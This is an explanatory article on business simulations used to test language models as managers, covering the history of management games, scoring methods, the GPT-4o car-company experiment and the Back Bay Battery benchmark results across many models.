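# Can language models run a business? What profit-and-loss simulations show about the "AI CEO"

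## What it means for a language model to run a simulated business

A business simulation is a program that takes management decisions, such as prices, orders and budgets, and computes the resulting sales, costs and cash. Business schools have taught with such programs since the 1950s. Since 2024 researchers have also used them to test language models, which are AI systems, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, that read a text prompt and write a reply. The model manages an invented company for months or years of simulated time, and the researchers score it on profit, revenue, cash or whether the company survives. They want to know whether a language model can run a business. This is part of a larger question, whether an AI system could fill the decision-making role of a chief executive, an idea known as the "AI CEO".

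The question has become practical because language models have become good at short jobs. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) presents a Princeton University test in which a model runs a software start-up. The paper points out that the usual test jobs, such as fixing a fault in a program or completing a task on a website, have clear goals, take little time and give quick feedback. Running a company has few of these features.

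Some people in the industry already talk about handing the whole job of running a company to AI. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO" (transcript of *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He meant that AI would make the decisions, and he was willing to stay on for the public side of the role. By July 2026 he sounded different. The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* quotes him as saying that people "don't really want an AI CEO", because they want to know which person is responsible. That is mostly about what people will accept, but he also said that AI systems struggle with a kind of judgement that people are good at, and a test can provide evidence about that.

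The same month, the start-up Skyfall AI announced that it wanted to buy a small software or e-commerce firm for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of the business, including pricing, marketing and finance, according to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026). *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by November the company owned three businesses and its system, Steve-001, was running them.

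### Where management games come from

Business games grew out of war games. In 1955 the RAND Corporation developed Monopologs, whose players managed inventories in a simplified version of the US Air Force's supply system. *Business Games* (Acer, 1960), an early survey of the field, lists its success among the reasons people tried the same with companies. The first widely known business game, made for the American Management Association to train executives, followed in 1956. *The Use of Decision Simulations in Management Training Programs* (Faria and Schumacher, 1984) describes five teams running competing firms in an industry with one product. Each quarter the teams decided on price, production volume, budgets, research and marketing, and a computer sent back reports on sales, revenues, costs and profits. Business schools adopted the idea quickly, and in a 1967 survey, 94 percent of the schools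 that replied used simulations somewhere in their teaching.

Acer's account of a round of play would need few changes today. A team studied its figures and had ten to twenty minutes to settle a quarter's decisions. The computer, usually an IBM 650, put those decisions into equations, and the results became the situation from which the team had to plan the next quarter. Designers built in delays, since new equipment takes time to install and advertising takes time to work, and most games penalised teams that kept changing course. Acer wrote the whole thing as

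$$E = f(X_i, Y_j)$$

where $E$ is the firm's goal, the $X_i$ are the things it controls (price, production, marketing) and the $Y_j$ are the things it does not (competitors, chance, the rules of the model itself). He also noticed what the formula leaves out. The games assumed that a dollar bought every firm the same talent and the same leadership, so management shrank to "putting the proper number of dollars into a given area". Much the same holds for many of the newer simulations, and it matters for what they can show about a chief executive's wider duties.

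Simulations appealed to teachers because years of business fit into a day and a bankruptcy does no real harm. Researchers who test language models want those things too, but they also want to restart the same company from the same position with a different manager, which is impossible with a real firm. Allen and McDonald (2026) make this case for using an established teaching simulation in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* They argue that earlier studies mostly gave models one-off tasks, such as writing or rating a business plan, in which the models never had to deal with the consequences of their decisions. The drawback of simulations is that they are less realistic. *Business Arena* (2026), another simulated marketplace for models, says that simple environments are easier to score but lack much of what makes business difficult.

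### How a model manages a firm

A language model only produces text from text, so it cannot open a spreadsheet or place an order on its own. Researchers therefore use a harness, software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory and passes its decisions to the simulation. The cycle is roughly the same in every test. The model receives a report on the state of the company and makes its choices. The simulator calculates how customers and competitors respond and how that affects the accounts, then sends the model a new report. This repeats until the simulated period ends or the company fails. Tests differ considerably in how much the model may do between reports.

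In the simpler format, the model fills in a form once for each of eight simulated years. Each time, Allen and McDonald's program opens the teaching simulation in a web browser and copies out what a student would see: sales, customer preferences, research results, finances and market news. The model replies with 14 numbers and an explanation of its strategy. The numbers are a sales forecast, a price and five research budgets for each of the firm's two battery technologies. The program checks that the numbers are in the right format and within budget, sends them back for correction up to three times if they are not, and enters them in the browser.

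The open-ended format turns the model into an agent, meaning that it acts through tools over many steps towards a goal, with no person directing each step. In Chen and colleagues' simulated start-up, the agent has a company database of 19 tables and 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large customers. It works by writing and running programs. It can take any number of actions within a simulated week, such as looking up who cancelled, testing a forecast, changing a price and then checking the results. The next week begins only when the agent issues the command to advance. *CoffeeBench* (2026), from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, works similarly, but has six agents that run the farms, roasters and retailers of a coffee supply chain and must also negotiate with one another.

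The two formats test somewhat different things. With a form, every model gets the same information and only its judgement about the numbers can vary. An open-ended agent must also decide what to look up, write code that works and keep usable notes, and failing at any of these can lead to a poor result. Notes matter because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Chen and colleagues found that ready-made harnesses did not manage this text reliably enough over 500 days, so they built their own. At the start of each simulated week, it wipes the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the standing instructions and one memory file, which the agent edits itself. If the agent did not write something down, it has to retrieve it from the database again. The score also depends on the harness. Two of the models they tested took far fewer actions per simulated day, and did worse,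 when run in commercial harnesses meant for programmers.

In all these tests, a run is one complete play, from the start to the finish or to bankruptcy. The horizon is the length of business time the model has to manage: 90 days in *CoffeeBench*, 500 days in the start-up, eight years in the battery firm, and 20 years in the football club of *FM-Bench* (2026). A longer horizon can involve fewer rounds of decisions. The battery firm's eight years take eight rounds, while the start-up's 500 days take about seventy.

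A simulation's seed is the number that fixes its random events, so that different managers can face the same ones. Chen and colleagues gave every model three runs, all with seed 42. They also kept the sources of chance separate, so that an agent that pays for market research discovers the same customer groups in the same order, regardless of its advertising decisions. The runs still turn out differently because a model's replies vary and small differences grow. *CEO Arena* (2026), which is a separate test from the Princeton one despite its name, uses three seeds (11, 29 and 47) over 500 days, so each model faces three different sets of random events. The battery simulation needs no seed because the same decisions always produce the same result.

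### Revenue, profit and cash

These tests measure success differently, and the choice of measure can decide which model wins. Revenue is what customers pay for goods. Profit is revenue minus the costs of the same period. Cash is the money in the bank.

For example, suppose a lamp shop starts the month with $5,000. The shop buys lamps for $20 each and sells them for $40. Its rent and wages come to $1,500, and customers buy 100 lamps that month. The shop must pay its supplier by the end of the month for every lamp it ordered, and the number ordered is the only figure not yet set.

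| | Shop orders 100 lamps | Shop orders 400 lamps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue (100 lamps at $40) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of the lamps sold (100 at $20) | −$2,000 | −$2,000 |
| Rent and wages | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| **Profit** | **$500** | **$500** |
| Cash at the start | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Received from customers | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Paid for rent and wages | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Paid to the supplier | −$2,000 | −$8,000 |
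| **Cash at the end** | **$5,500** | **−$500** |

The profit is the same in both columns because accountants subtract a lamp's cost from profit only when the shop sells the lamp. The money leaves the bank account straight away. In the second column, the shop has made $500 but cannot pay its bills, and it has 300 unsold lamps in the back room that cost $6,000. Any order above 375 lamps would have left it unable to pay.

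In Chen and colleagues' test, the run ends if the start-up's cash falls below zero on any day, and the final score is the cash balance on the last day. *CoffeeBench* scores net income, or profit. Allen and McDonald combine total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the newer technology, reasoning that a firm with high profits but no future product has been managed only half well. The same decisions could score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

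### Why the decisions are hard to make together

None of the lamp shop's choices is difficult alone, but each one changes the right answer to the others. The best price and the best order size, for example, depend on each other. Suppose that cutting the price from $40 to $30 would double demand to 200 lamps. For the shop that ordered 100, the cut is a mistake, because it sells the same 100 lamps for less and turns a $500 profit into a $500 loss. For the shop that ordered 400, the same cut saves the business. It sells 200 lamps, takes in $6,000, and ends the month with $1,500 in the bank.

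In Chen and colleagues' simulated software company, computing capacity plays the part that inventory plays in a shop. A lower price or more advertising brings in customers, whose use of the product loads the servers. If the firm has not paid for enough capacity, the service gets worse for everybody. Customers compare what they get with what they pay, and some cancel. The firm's reputation suffers, and next month's advertising brings in fewer people for the same money. The designers wanted it to be hard to isolate one cause and improve it step by step.

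Advertising, development and research cost money at once, but any revenue they bring in arrives weeks later. In the battery firm, it may take several years to learn whether a research programme was worth the money. A manager looking at a bad month therefore cannot easily tell whether the plan is failing or has not paid off yet, and by the time the figures are clear, the money has been spent. Allen and McDonald list this slow and noisy feedback among the features that distinguish strategic decisions, which also depend on one another and can be only partly reversed.

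Rivals add a further difficulty. *FM-Bench* uses the word "management" only for running an organisation against competitors who want the same opportunities, over a period long enough for early decisions to change the conditions for later ones. Several of the best-known tests do not meet this definition. In the battery simulation, for instance, competition appears only as news items and pressure on prices.

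A model can also understand all this and still fail to act on it. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) found that models often wrote a relevant diagnosis of a problem in their notes but didn't change their purchases in time. The paper treats diagnosing a problem, changing behaviour and improving the business as separate achievements. A well-written memo from a model is therefore weak evidence that it is managing the business well.

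### What to compare a score with

A closing balance of $2 million is hard to interpret without knowing how others would have done with the same company. The most common comparison is with other language models, which ranks them but doesn't show whether any of them managed the company well. Comparison with people is more informative, though the result depends on which people are chosen. Allen and McDonald use 249 students from a leading American business school and count only each student's first attempt, because the models were also new to the simulation.

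A rule-based baseline uses fixed decision rules instead of a language model to manage the business. Chen and colleagues' version holds prices steady, spends on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. Such baselines are harder to beat than their simplicity suggests, because they are tuned in advance. Chen and colleagues tried many settings of their rules on the simulator and kept the best, and *CEO Arena* likewise chose its fixed policy after a search across 75 simulated worlds. A model's loss to one of these baselines still shows that a decent result was possible without clever adaptation during the run.

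The last yardstick, the do-nothing baseline, is the result of taking no business action at all. It can be surprisingly strong when a simulation starts with an established business whose customers keep paying for a while. If the lamp shop orders and sells nothing, it pays $1,500 in rent and wages and ends the month with $3,500. This is $4,000 more than it would have if the manager ordered 400 lamps and kept the old price. It is also $2,000 more in cash than if the manager ordered 400 and then saved the shop by cutting the price, though in that case the shop would also have 200 unsold lamps that cost $4,000.

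## A car maker and a retailer in the first management games

The experiment that did much to spread the idea of an AI CEO had only some of these yardsticks. In 2024, Hamza Mudassir of Cambridge Judge Business School and three colleagues gave a simulated car company to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released that May, and compared it with people playing the same game. They published the results in the management magazine *Harvard Business Review* as "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs". In September 2025, Berdymyrat Ovezmyradov, who writes business games for logistics courses, published a test in which five free chatbots ran a simulated retailer for twelve months. Both tests are simpler than most that followed.

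### The car company

The experiment ran from February to July 2024 with 344 participants, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). Heise online's *AI as boss* describes them as students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. The "human CEOs" of the title were therefore students and bank managers playing the role of CEO.

The researchers called their game a "coarse-grained digital twin of the US automotive industry", meaning a simplified mathematical model of the real market. It used data on past prices and car sales, and included shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic. Each round covered one financial year and offered more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions, with no fixed winning formula. A large part of the work was designing cars, which meant weighing the available parts and the price against what customers wanted. Entrepreneur's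 *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*, a reprint of a Business Insider article, gives 250,000 possible combinations for that task.

Players had to raise the company's market capitalisation (the combined value of its shares) and keep their job for as long as possible. A virtual board of directors set performance targets and could fire them. The two goals can conflict, because a company that puts everything into growth this year has less to fall back on if sales collapse next year.

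GPT-4o beat the two best students and the two best managers on almost every measure. Mudassir told Business Insider that these measures included profitability, product design, inventory and pricing. He thought the model's cars were better partly because people have personal tastes, such as in a car's shape, while the model treated the design as a puzzle about what customers valued.

The pandemic slump then hit, and the board fired GPT-4o sooner than any of the students. After its early successes, the model had pursued growth and profit as hard as it could, and it did not adapt in time when the market fell. The best students had grown more carefully and stayed flexible enough to change their strategy.

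A player can lead on most measures and still lose the job early. Suppose one manager makes $100 million a year for four years before the board removes them, and another makes $70 million a year for eight. The first earns more in each year that both are in charge, but $160 million less in total. Neither the school nor the two news outlets gave the profits, the market values or the year in which anyone lost the job, so readers cannot tell how large GPT-4o's lead was, or whether it would remain if results were added up over the whole game.

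### Why the board fired GPT-4o

The researchers attributed the dismissal to the model's lack of human qualities. They wrote that highly disruptive events "require human intuition and foresight", according to *Human brain vs AI*, a later account from Cambridge Judge Business School. The account also contrasts the model with human executives, who build in flexibility.

The results fit this explanation badly. According to heise online, the bank managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o by playing aggressively for the short term, and the board fired them sooner than the students. Business Insider reported that executives and students both coped with the shock better than the model. Both accounts can be right if the managers outlasted GPT-4o but not the students. Even so, playing style seems to explain most of the difference, since cautious players lasted longer than aggressive ones, and experienced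 managers were among the aggressive ones.

An aggressive style could also have come from the instructions. The researchers wrote that "untuned" models, those without special training for the task, can produce strong results "when properly prompted", so they clearly thought the wording mattered. A model told to maximise share value may well take risks that it would avoid if warned about bad years and impatient directors. The published accounts of the experiment do not include the prompts.

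The shock was also not entirely new. Mudassir compared the model to a chief executive facing Covid for the first time, but by 2024 the participants had all lived through the pandemic, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on text written during and after it. The hard part was probably giving up some profit in good years in case of such a shock, rather than understanding what a pandemic does to car sales.

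The researchers could have used the simulation to separate these explanations by replaying the same company without the slump, moving the slump to a different year, or changing one line of the prompt. The accounts include no such comparisons and do not give the number of games GPT-4o played. If it played only once, its dismissal may not be typical of how it performs. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so the result is weak evidence of how models released two years later would handle the same slump.

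GPT-4o's lead on the ordinary measures is more impressive because its human opponents were the best four of 344 people. But the best players in a large group are usually lucky as well as good, and two students and two managers are too few to show how the groups differ. Allen and McDonald later avoided this problem with their much larger student group.

The game came from Strategize.inc, an education-technology start-up that Mudassir founded and where Amal Zahra, one of his three co-authors, worked as an AI researcher. Their article predicted that AI systems fitted to a client's business might supplement or even replace consultancies such as McKinsey, and a strategy start-up could hope to do well in that market. Mudassir and his co-authors reported the model's failure openly, but the game's designers chose how strongly it rewarded growth, when the slump came and how much bad news the board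 would tolerate. Those settings could determine who got fired, so an independent check would need to vary them.

The authors concluded, more modestly than their title suggests, that AI could not take over the full responsibility of a CEO in markets that serve people, and they recommended it as an aid to planning. Mudassir suggested using several models for "war gaming", in which each plays a competitor, a lawmaker or an activist and the company tests its plans against them.

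The claim became broader as other people repeated it. McConnell (2025), in *Hamza Mudassir on AI outperforming CEOs and creating exec digital twins*, introduced a podcast interview by saying that the model had outperformed "hundreds of MBA students and executives", except during unpredictable events. The researchers reported a comparison with four people, though the broader claim is a reasonable inference if they picked those four as the best players by the same measures on which GPT-4o beat them.

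### The retailer

Ovezmyradov's test was closer to the business games of the 1950s, with a report on the company followed by a page of decisions. Every month, each of the five chatbots set a price, an order size and a marketing budget. It also made forecasts and decided on hiring, loans, and spending on training and research. Ovezmyradov compared the chatbots on profit, revenue and market share.

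The forecasts are a useful addition because a manager can earn a good profit by luck, but one who also predicts next month's sales closely is more likely to understand the market. The spreadsheet is useful too, since anyone with the file can trace a decision through the formulas to its effect on profit. The free chatbots are a weaker choice. They make the test cheap to repeat, but companies often change the model behind a free chat page, so someone who enters the same reports a few months later may be testing a different system.

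Ovezmyradov had been developing spreadsheet games for students since 2016. The first was a version of the beer game, which MIT introduced in the early 1960s. Players run a supply chain from factory to shop. The game teaches the "bullwhip effect", in which a small change in what customers buy leads to larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain because everyone overreacts to shortages.

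The classroom version of the retail game keeps the features that cause this. Goods arrive two months after the retailer orders them. The retailer pays to store unsold goods, and running out also costs it money because customers have to wait for the next delivery. If students don't know where to begin, instructors tell them to copy the previous year's figures of 5,000 units a month at $100 each.

A sensible manager can go wrong under these rules. Suppose customers have been buying 5,000 units a month, and from March they want 6,000. The manager sees each month's results before placing the next month's order. After the first shortage, the manager orders 9,000 units a month until no customers are waiting.

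| Month | Units ordered | Units arriving | Units customers want | Units still owed to customers | Unsold units |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| March | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| April | 9,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| May | 9,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| June | 9,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| July | 6,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| August | 3,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

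The April order is the right size, because when it arrives in June the shop needs 6,000 units for that month's customers and 3,000 for those still waiting. Repeating the order in May and June is a mistake, because the goods to clear the queue are already on their way, even though the reports still show it growing. By the end of August the shop has a month's sales in storage, although demand has not changed since March.

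To avoid this, a chatbot has to keep track of its earlier orders and subtract them from what it needs now. This is more bookkeeping than strategy, but a chatbot that doesn't do it can lose money even if its market analysis is good.

The delay also limits what a twelve-month game can show. In the example, one misreading takes from April to August to play out, so a year has room for only a few such episodes. If goods take two months to arrive, those ordered in November and December come too late to sell before the year ends. Other spending, such as training and research, also brings its benefits slowly, so a manager who knows that the game stops in December can raise the final profit by cutting it in the autumn, even though this weakens the company.

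Each chatbot ran the retailer for one simulated year, so each has only one final profit to compare. The winner made more profit than four other chatbots, but it might not win again, even if it replayed the same year from the same starting position.

### Later shops

Shop simulations have since become more detailed. *RetailBench* (2026) simulates a supermarket day by day and includes suppliers, shelf space, customer reviews, returns and news events, all of which affect later sales or cash.

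*KiranaBench* (2026) simulates a neighbourhood shop for 30 days. Before testing any model, it set two baselines by running the shop with a rule-based script for a sensible shopkeeper and then with nobody in charge. Two other scripts finished between these baselines in the expected order, which is good evidence that the simulator rewards better management. Each model then ran the shop through several versions of the month.

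| Who ran the shop | Profit over 30 days, in rupees |
|---|---:|
| Scripted shopkeeper | 103,434 |
| Gemma 4, best run | 37,226 |
| Qwen3.8, average | 13,683 |
| Gemma 4, average | −3,730 |
| Gemma 4, worst run | −40,762 |
| Nobody | −114,995 |
| LFM2.5, average | −126,554 |
| gpt-oss, average | −193,411 |

No model performed nearly as well as the script. LFM2.5 and gpt-oss did worse than doing nothing in every version of the month, because they kept ordering and paying for goods they could not sell. All four models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better.

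Gemma 4 had the best single run of any model, so a test that used only that version of the month would have ranked it first. On average, however, it lost money, and Qwen3.8 came out ahead. *CEO Arena* guards against misleading single results by spreading its main comparison over 27 simulated markets, which gives 24 results for each model.

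## A battery maker over eight simulated years

GPT-4o was fired early in the car-company game, but it did better than the average business student at running a simulated battery maker. Allen and McDonald had 34 language models, including GPT-4o, each run the same company and compared them with 249 students instead of four selected players. Several lighter models from early 2025 beat the student average. GPT-5 and some other flagship models fell below it because they earned good profits from the old product but invested very little in its potential replacement. That result held up in some of the researchers' own checks but looked much weaker in others.

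### The game

Back Bay Battery is a classroom exercise that Clayton Christensen and Willy Shih wrote for Harvard Business School Publishing. It is about the "innovator's dilemma", a phrase Christensen made famous. A firm with a profitable product sees a new technology that is worse for most customers today but may win the market later, and every dollar it spends on the new technology reduces this year's profit. Forio, which makes the simulation, calls the player the company's CEO. The briefing in Allen and McDonald's study says "general manager", which is more accurate because the player only forecasts sales, sets prices and divides up a research budget.

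The established product is the absorbed glass mat (AGM) battery, a sealed lead-acid battery that brings in about 80 percent of revenue at the start. According to the players' background reading, Harvard Business Publishing's *Strategic Innovation Simulation*, AGM batteries cost about three times as much as ordinary lead-acid batteries but last roughly twice as long, and they are still much cheaper than lithium-ion batteries. The rest of the revenue comes from the supercapacitor, a newer storage device that suits only a few customers so far. The firm sells to the car, warehouse-equipment and backup-power markets, and customers in each market want different features.

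The 14 numbers a player enters each year include a sales forecast for each product, and the forecasts do more than test the player's understanding. The firm may spend at most 3 percent of its forecast revenue on research, so a more optimistic forecast gives it more research money. The dismissal rules limit this trick. They depend on how far unit sales miss the forecast:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\text{actual units} - \text{forecast units}}{\text{forecast units}}$$

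The manager loses the job if this figure reaches −50 percent in any year, or stays below −20 percent for more than three years. The run also ends after three loss-making years in a row.

If a manager expects to sell $160 million worth of batteries, an honest forecast allows $4.8 million for research. A forecast of $200 million allows $6 million, but sales of $160 million would then fall 20 percent short, which is about the most the rules allow over several years. A manager who doubles the forecast doubles the research budget but is fired the same year for missing the forecast by too much.

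### Why the new battery needs money early

Around year 4, cheap foreign competition causes a slump in the AGM business that Allen and McDonald describe as largely unavoidable. A good manager can soften it by funding research into cheaper production beforehand and cutting prices at the right moment.

One workable plan is to ignore the supercapacitor and spend nearly everything on making AGM batteries more cheaply. Margins improve year after year, and total profit can be high. But the firm reaches the last years with a shrinking market and nothing to replace it, and is usually weaker than when the manager took over. This plan is pure exploitation, which means earning from what the firm already does well. The organisation theorist James March made that term standard in 1991, along with exploration, which here means spending on the supercapacitor. Exploration costs money now and may pay later.

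Supercapacitor research does not reward small experiments. The product has to pass a threshold on the features that customers find lacking, such as how much energy it stores, before demand takes off. Suppose the threshold is $8 million of research on energy storage, and strong sales begin the year after the firm reaches it. (The real thresholds are more complicated.)

| Research on the supercapacitor | Passes the threshold | Years of strong sales before the game ends |
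|---|---|---:|
| $2 million a year on energy storage, from year 1 | End of year 4 | 4 |
| $2 million a year on energy storage, from year 4 | End of year 7 | 1 |
| $2 million on energy storage in year 1, then nothing | Never | 0 |
| $2 million a year from year 1, split equally among five features | Never | 0 |

The last two firms spend money and get nothing for it. The firm in the second row waits for the slump as proof that the old product is in trouble, which leaves little time to earn anything from the new one. It may also have less to spend on research when it most needs a new product. If the slump cuts forecast revenue from $160 million to $120 million, the research limit falls from $4.8 million to $3.6 million.

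A manager can also move too early. Spending the whole budget on the supercapacitor in the first years lets the AGM business, which funds the research, decline. The company then loses money, and the manager is dismissed. The highest scores usually come from spending modestly and steadily on one or two supercapacitor features from the start, with enough left over to keep reducing AGM costs until the new market opens.

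### Three results in one score

Nobody tells the player which result matters most. The students got no instruction to maximise profit, revenue or growth, and the models' standard prompt only asked them to make the year's strategic decisions. Allen and McDonald therefore combined three results. $P$ is total profit over the run. $N$ is revenue from the new technology in the final year, a rough sign of how well placed the firm is for the future. $R$ is total revenue minus $N$, so that the same sales do not count twice. They scaled each from 0, for the lowest run in the data, to 1, for the highest, and took the average:

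$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}+\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}+\frac{N-N_{\min}}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}\right)$$

The next table applies this to two invented firms, one that looks after only the old battery and one that balances the two. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Lowest run | Highest run | Old-battery firm | Scaled | Balanced firm | Scaled |
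|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total profit ($P$) | −100 | 300 | 220 | 0.80 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Other revenue ($R$) | 400 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 1,600 | 0.60 |
| Final-year revenue, new technology ($N$) | 0 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 240 | 0.60 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.38** | | **0.57** |

The balanced firm clearly has the higher score, despite making less than half the profit. But if profit counted for 60 percent of the score and the other two results for 20 percent each, the old-battery firm would narrowly win, 0.55 to 0.54. Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the weights and say readers should read it alongside the three separate results.

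Weighting the three parts of the score equally also favours growth more than it seems to. Total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology had a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs, so two of the parts reward much the same thing, and only one rewards profit. A run with the highest profit and the lowest results on the other two parts would score 0.33.

Another problem with the scaling is that each firm's score depends on the other firms' results. Suppose one new run in the example earns $1,200 million from the new technology in its final year. The balanced firm's score on that measure falls from 0.60 to 0.20, and its total score drops to 0.43. The old-battery firm's total barely changes, at 0.37. The balanced firm's lead shrinks from 0.18 to 0.06, although neither firm has changed anything. Scores from two sets of runs are therefore comparable only if researchers scale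 both against the same lowest and highest results. Profits and revenues in dollars do not have this problem.

### Disguising a famous case

Business schools have used Back Bay Battery for years, and teaching notes about it are on the internet, where AI companies collect training text. A model might therefore recognise the case and repeat the recommended solution. To prevent this, Allen and McDonald's program replaced every telltale name before the text reached the model. Back Bay Battery became EnergyCo, the AGM battery became the AeroBond Matrix, and the supercapacitor became the Quantum Storage Cell. It also renamed customer groups and technical features, and the researchers reworded the opening briefing.

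They then tested the disguise on six models. When asked how to win Back Bay Battery, four of the six gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials, so the worry was justified. When asked about EnergyCo, none gave useful advice. Four described a simulation that does not exist, and two replied that they didn't know EnergyCo.

This shows that the new name alone does not prompt models to recall the old solution. It is weaker evidence about the game itself, where a model also sees an old product with 80 percent of revenue, a new one with 20 percent, a tight research budget and three groups of customers. A tougher check would show models the whole disguised briefing and ask whether it reminded them of a known case. Allen and McDonald accept that no disguise can rule out every trace of earlier exposure, but they argue that any leak would probably raise scores in general without changing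 the comparison between models. That holds only if the models remember the case about equally well, and the four-out-of-six result suggests that they don't. Still, memory is a poor explanation for the low scores of GPT-5 and its peers, since remembering the solution should have helped them.

### The students

The students were in the second year of their business degree, and each spent one or two hours on the game. Their average total profit was $62.1 million on revenue of $1,335 million. Allen and McDonald report a standard error of $5.1 million for the average profit, which implies a standard deviation of about $80 million between students, more than the average. Many students will therefore have done far better or far worse than average, so beating the average student is a fairly modest achievement.

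The students were taking a course on strategic innovation that covered exploration, exploitation and disruption, so they probably expected the new technology to matter before they opened the game. This gave them an advantage over the models, which received the briefing but not the course.

Other differences are harder to assess. The students played in their own time, in classes from 2018 to 2025, and the publisher changed the names of the two technologies between the 2020 and 2023 classes. Lecturers told the later classes not to use ChatGPT, but some students may have used it anyway. The earlier classes earned somewhat more revenue, but profits did not differ significantly from year to year. The comparison with the models is almost the same whichever classes the researchers use. They still call the students a reference point and treat the comparison between models as the main result.

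### What the models earned

Of the 34 models, 21 were commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 13 were open ones, such as versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. Where possible, the researchers used fixed, dated versions, so their results are easier to check than those from the free chatbots that ran Ovezmyradov's retailer. The open models generally scored much lower than the commercial ones.

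OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest average score, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the student average, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the oldest models in the test, scored well below it. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also finished below the students, only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo.

The three flagship models did well on total profit but poorly on both revenue measures, and they gave reasons for the decisions that led to this. GPT-5 proposed to "pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times" and a poor fit with current market demands. (QSC was the disguised name of the supercapacitor.) Gemini 2.5 Pro also refused to fund the new technology for a year, to save money for the old one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored higher, wrote of defending the core business while making "measured progress" with the new product.

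The flagship models' total revenue was also low because they tended to be dismissed earlier, and a run that ends in year 5 has fewer years of sales to add up. Since their profits were good, missed forecasts are a likelier reason for the dismissals than repeated losses. A model that bases its forecast of AGM sales on the previous year's will forecast far too much when the slump arrives. Even in the years before they were dismissed, though, their revenue was low for the profit they made.

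Allen and McDonald present the result as a decline over time, and suggest that companies may be training models for coding, chat and science in ways that weaken their strategy. They note that, up to about o4-mini, models that scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, also tended to run the battery firm better, but that this relationship reversed among the most recent models. They connect this with an argument by some strategy scholars that language models are mostly backward-looking. The dates of the versions they tested fit a decline only loosely.

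| Model | Date of version | Score against the average student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Above |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Above (highest of all) |
| o3 | April 2025 | Below |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Above |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Above |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Below |

The tested versions of o3 and o4-mini come from the same company and are both dated 16 April 2025, but one finished above the student average and the other below it. Claude Sonnet 4 is newer than o3 and did better. Whether a model is one of its company's lighter or most powerful ones seems to matter at least as much as its age, but it would take results from many more models to separate the two effects.

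### When nobody can lose the job

Allen and McDonald also ran the commercial models through the game's basic mode, which has no dismissals, to see whether the firing rules explained the result. The rules did not explain it for GPT-5 and o3, which again made high profits but earned little from the new technology, even with all eight years to play. This is the best evidence that these models neglected the supercapacitor and were not just unlucky with forecasts.

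The top of the ranking looked quite different, however. o3-mini, which had won the main test, did noticeably worse. The researchers found that its strength had come less from investing in the supercapacitor than from careful pricing, which lowered the risk of dismissal. In many runs it invested very little in the supercapacitor and still finished with about $50 million a year from it. Its winning score in the main test thus owed a good deal to avoiding dismissal, which is a real management skill but a different one from seeing a market shift coming and preparing for it.

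GPT-5.2, a flagship model that OpenAI released in December 2025, came first in the basic mode, where a missed forecast doesn't end the run. It did substantially better there than when it could be fired. Allen and McDonald report both exceptions in an endnote and say the other models kept roughly the same order. But the exceptions are the top model of the main test and one of the newest models available, so they make the claim that models got worse at strategy during 2025 much weaker.

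Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, their introduction to the journal issue containing the study, that state-of-the-art models had become worse at managing strategic uncertainty. That goes further than the evidence. It is safer to say that several flagship models of 2025 favoured the old business in this game, and that at least one later model could do well when the rules were lenient about its forecasting errors.

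In December 2025 the researchers added GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 to the test. In the main version of the game, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 finished below both the students and the better models from early 2025. The researchers have released their code and maintain a public results page, *BBB Benchmark*, which still describes a "recent regression" but names no model from 2026. The published results therefore only cover models up to December 2025 and don't show whether later models share the same bias.

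### Telling the models what to aim for

GPT-5 may have neglected the supercapacitor because it treated profit as the goal. That would be reasonable, since the standard prompt named no goal and many people would assume that a manager should make money. To test this explanation, Allen and McDonald reran the models with an added instruction to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing markets profitable.

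GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. They still scored lower than the lighter models had without the instruction, so misunderstanding the goal cannot fully explain their low scores. o3-mini and similar models got much worse. They spent too heavily on the new technology, let the AGM business lose money, and were fired much earlier.

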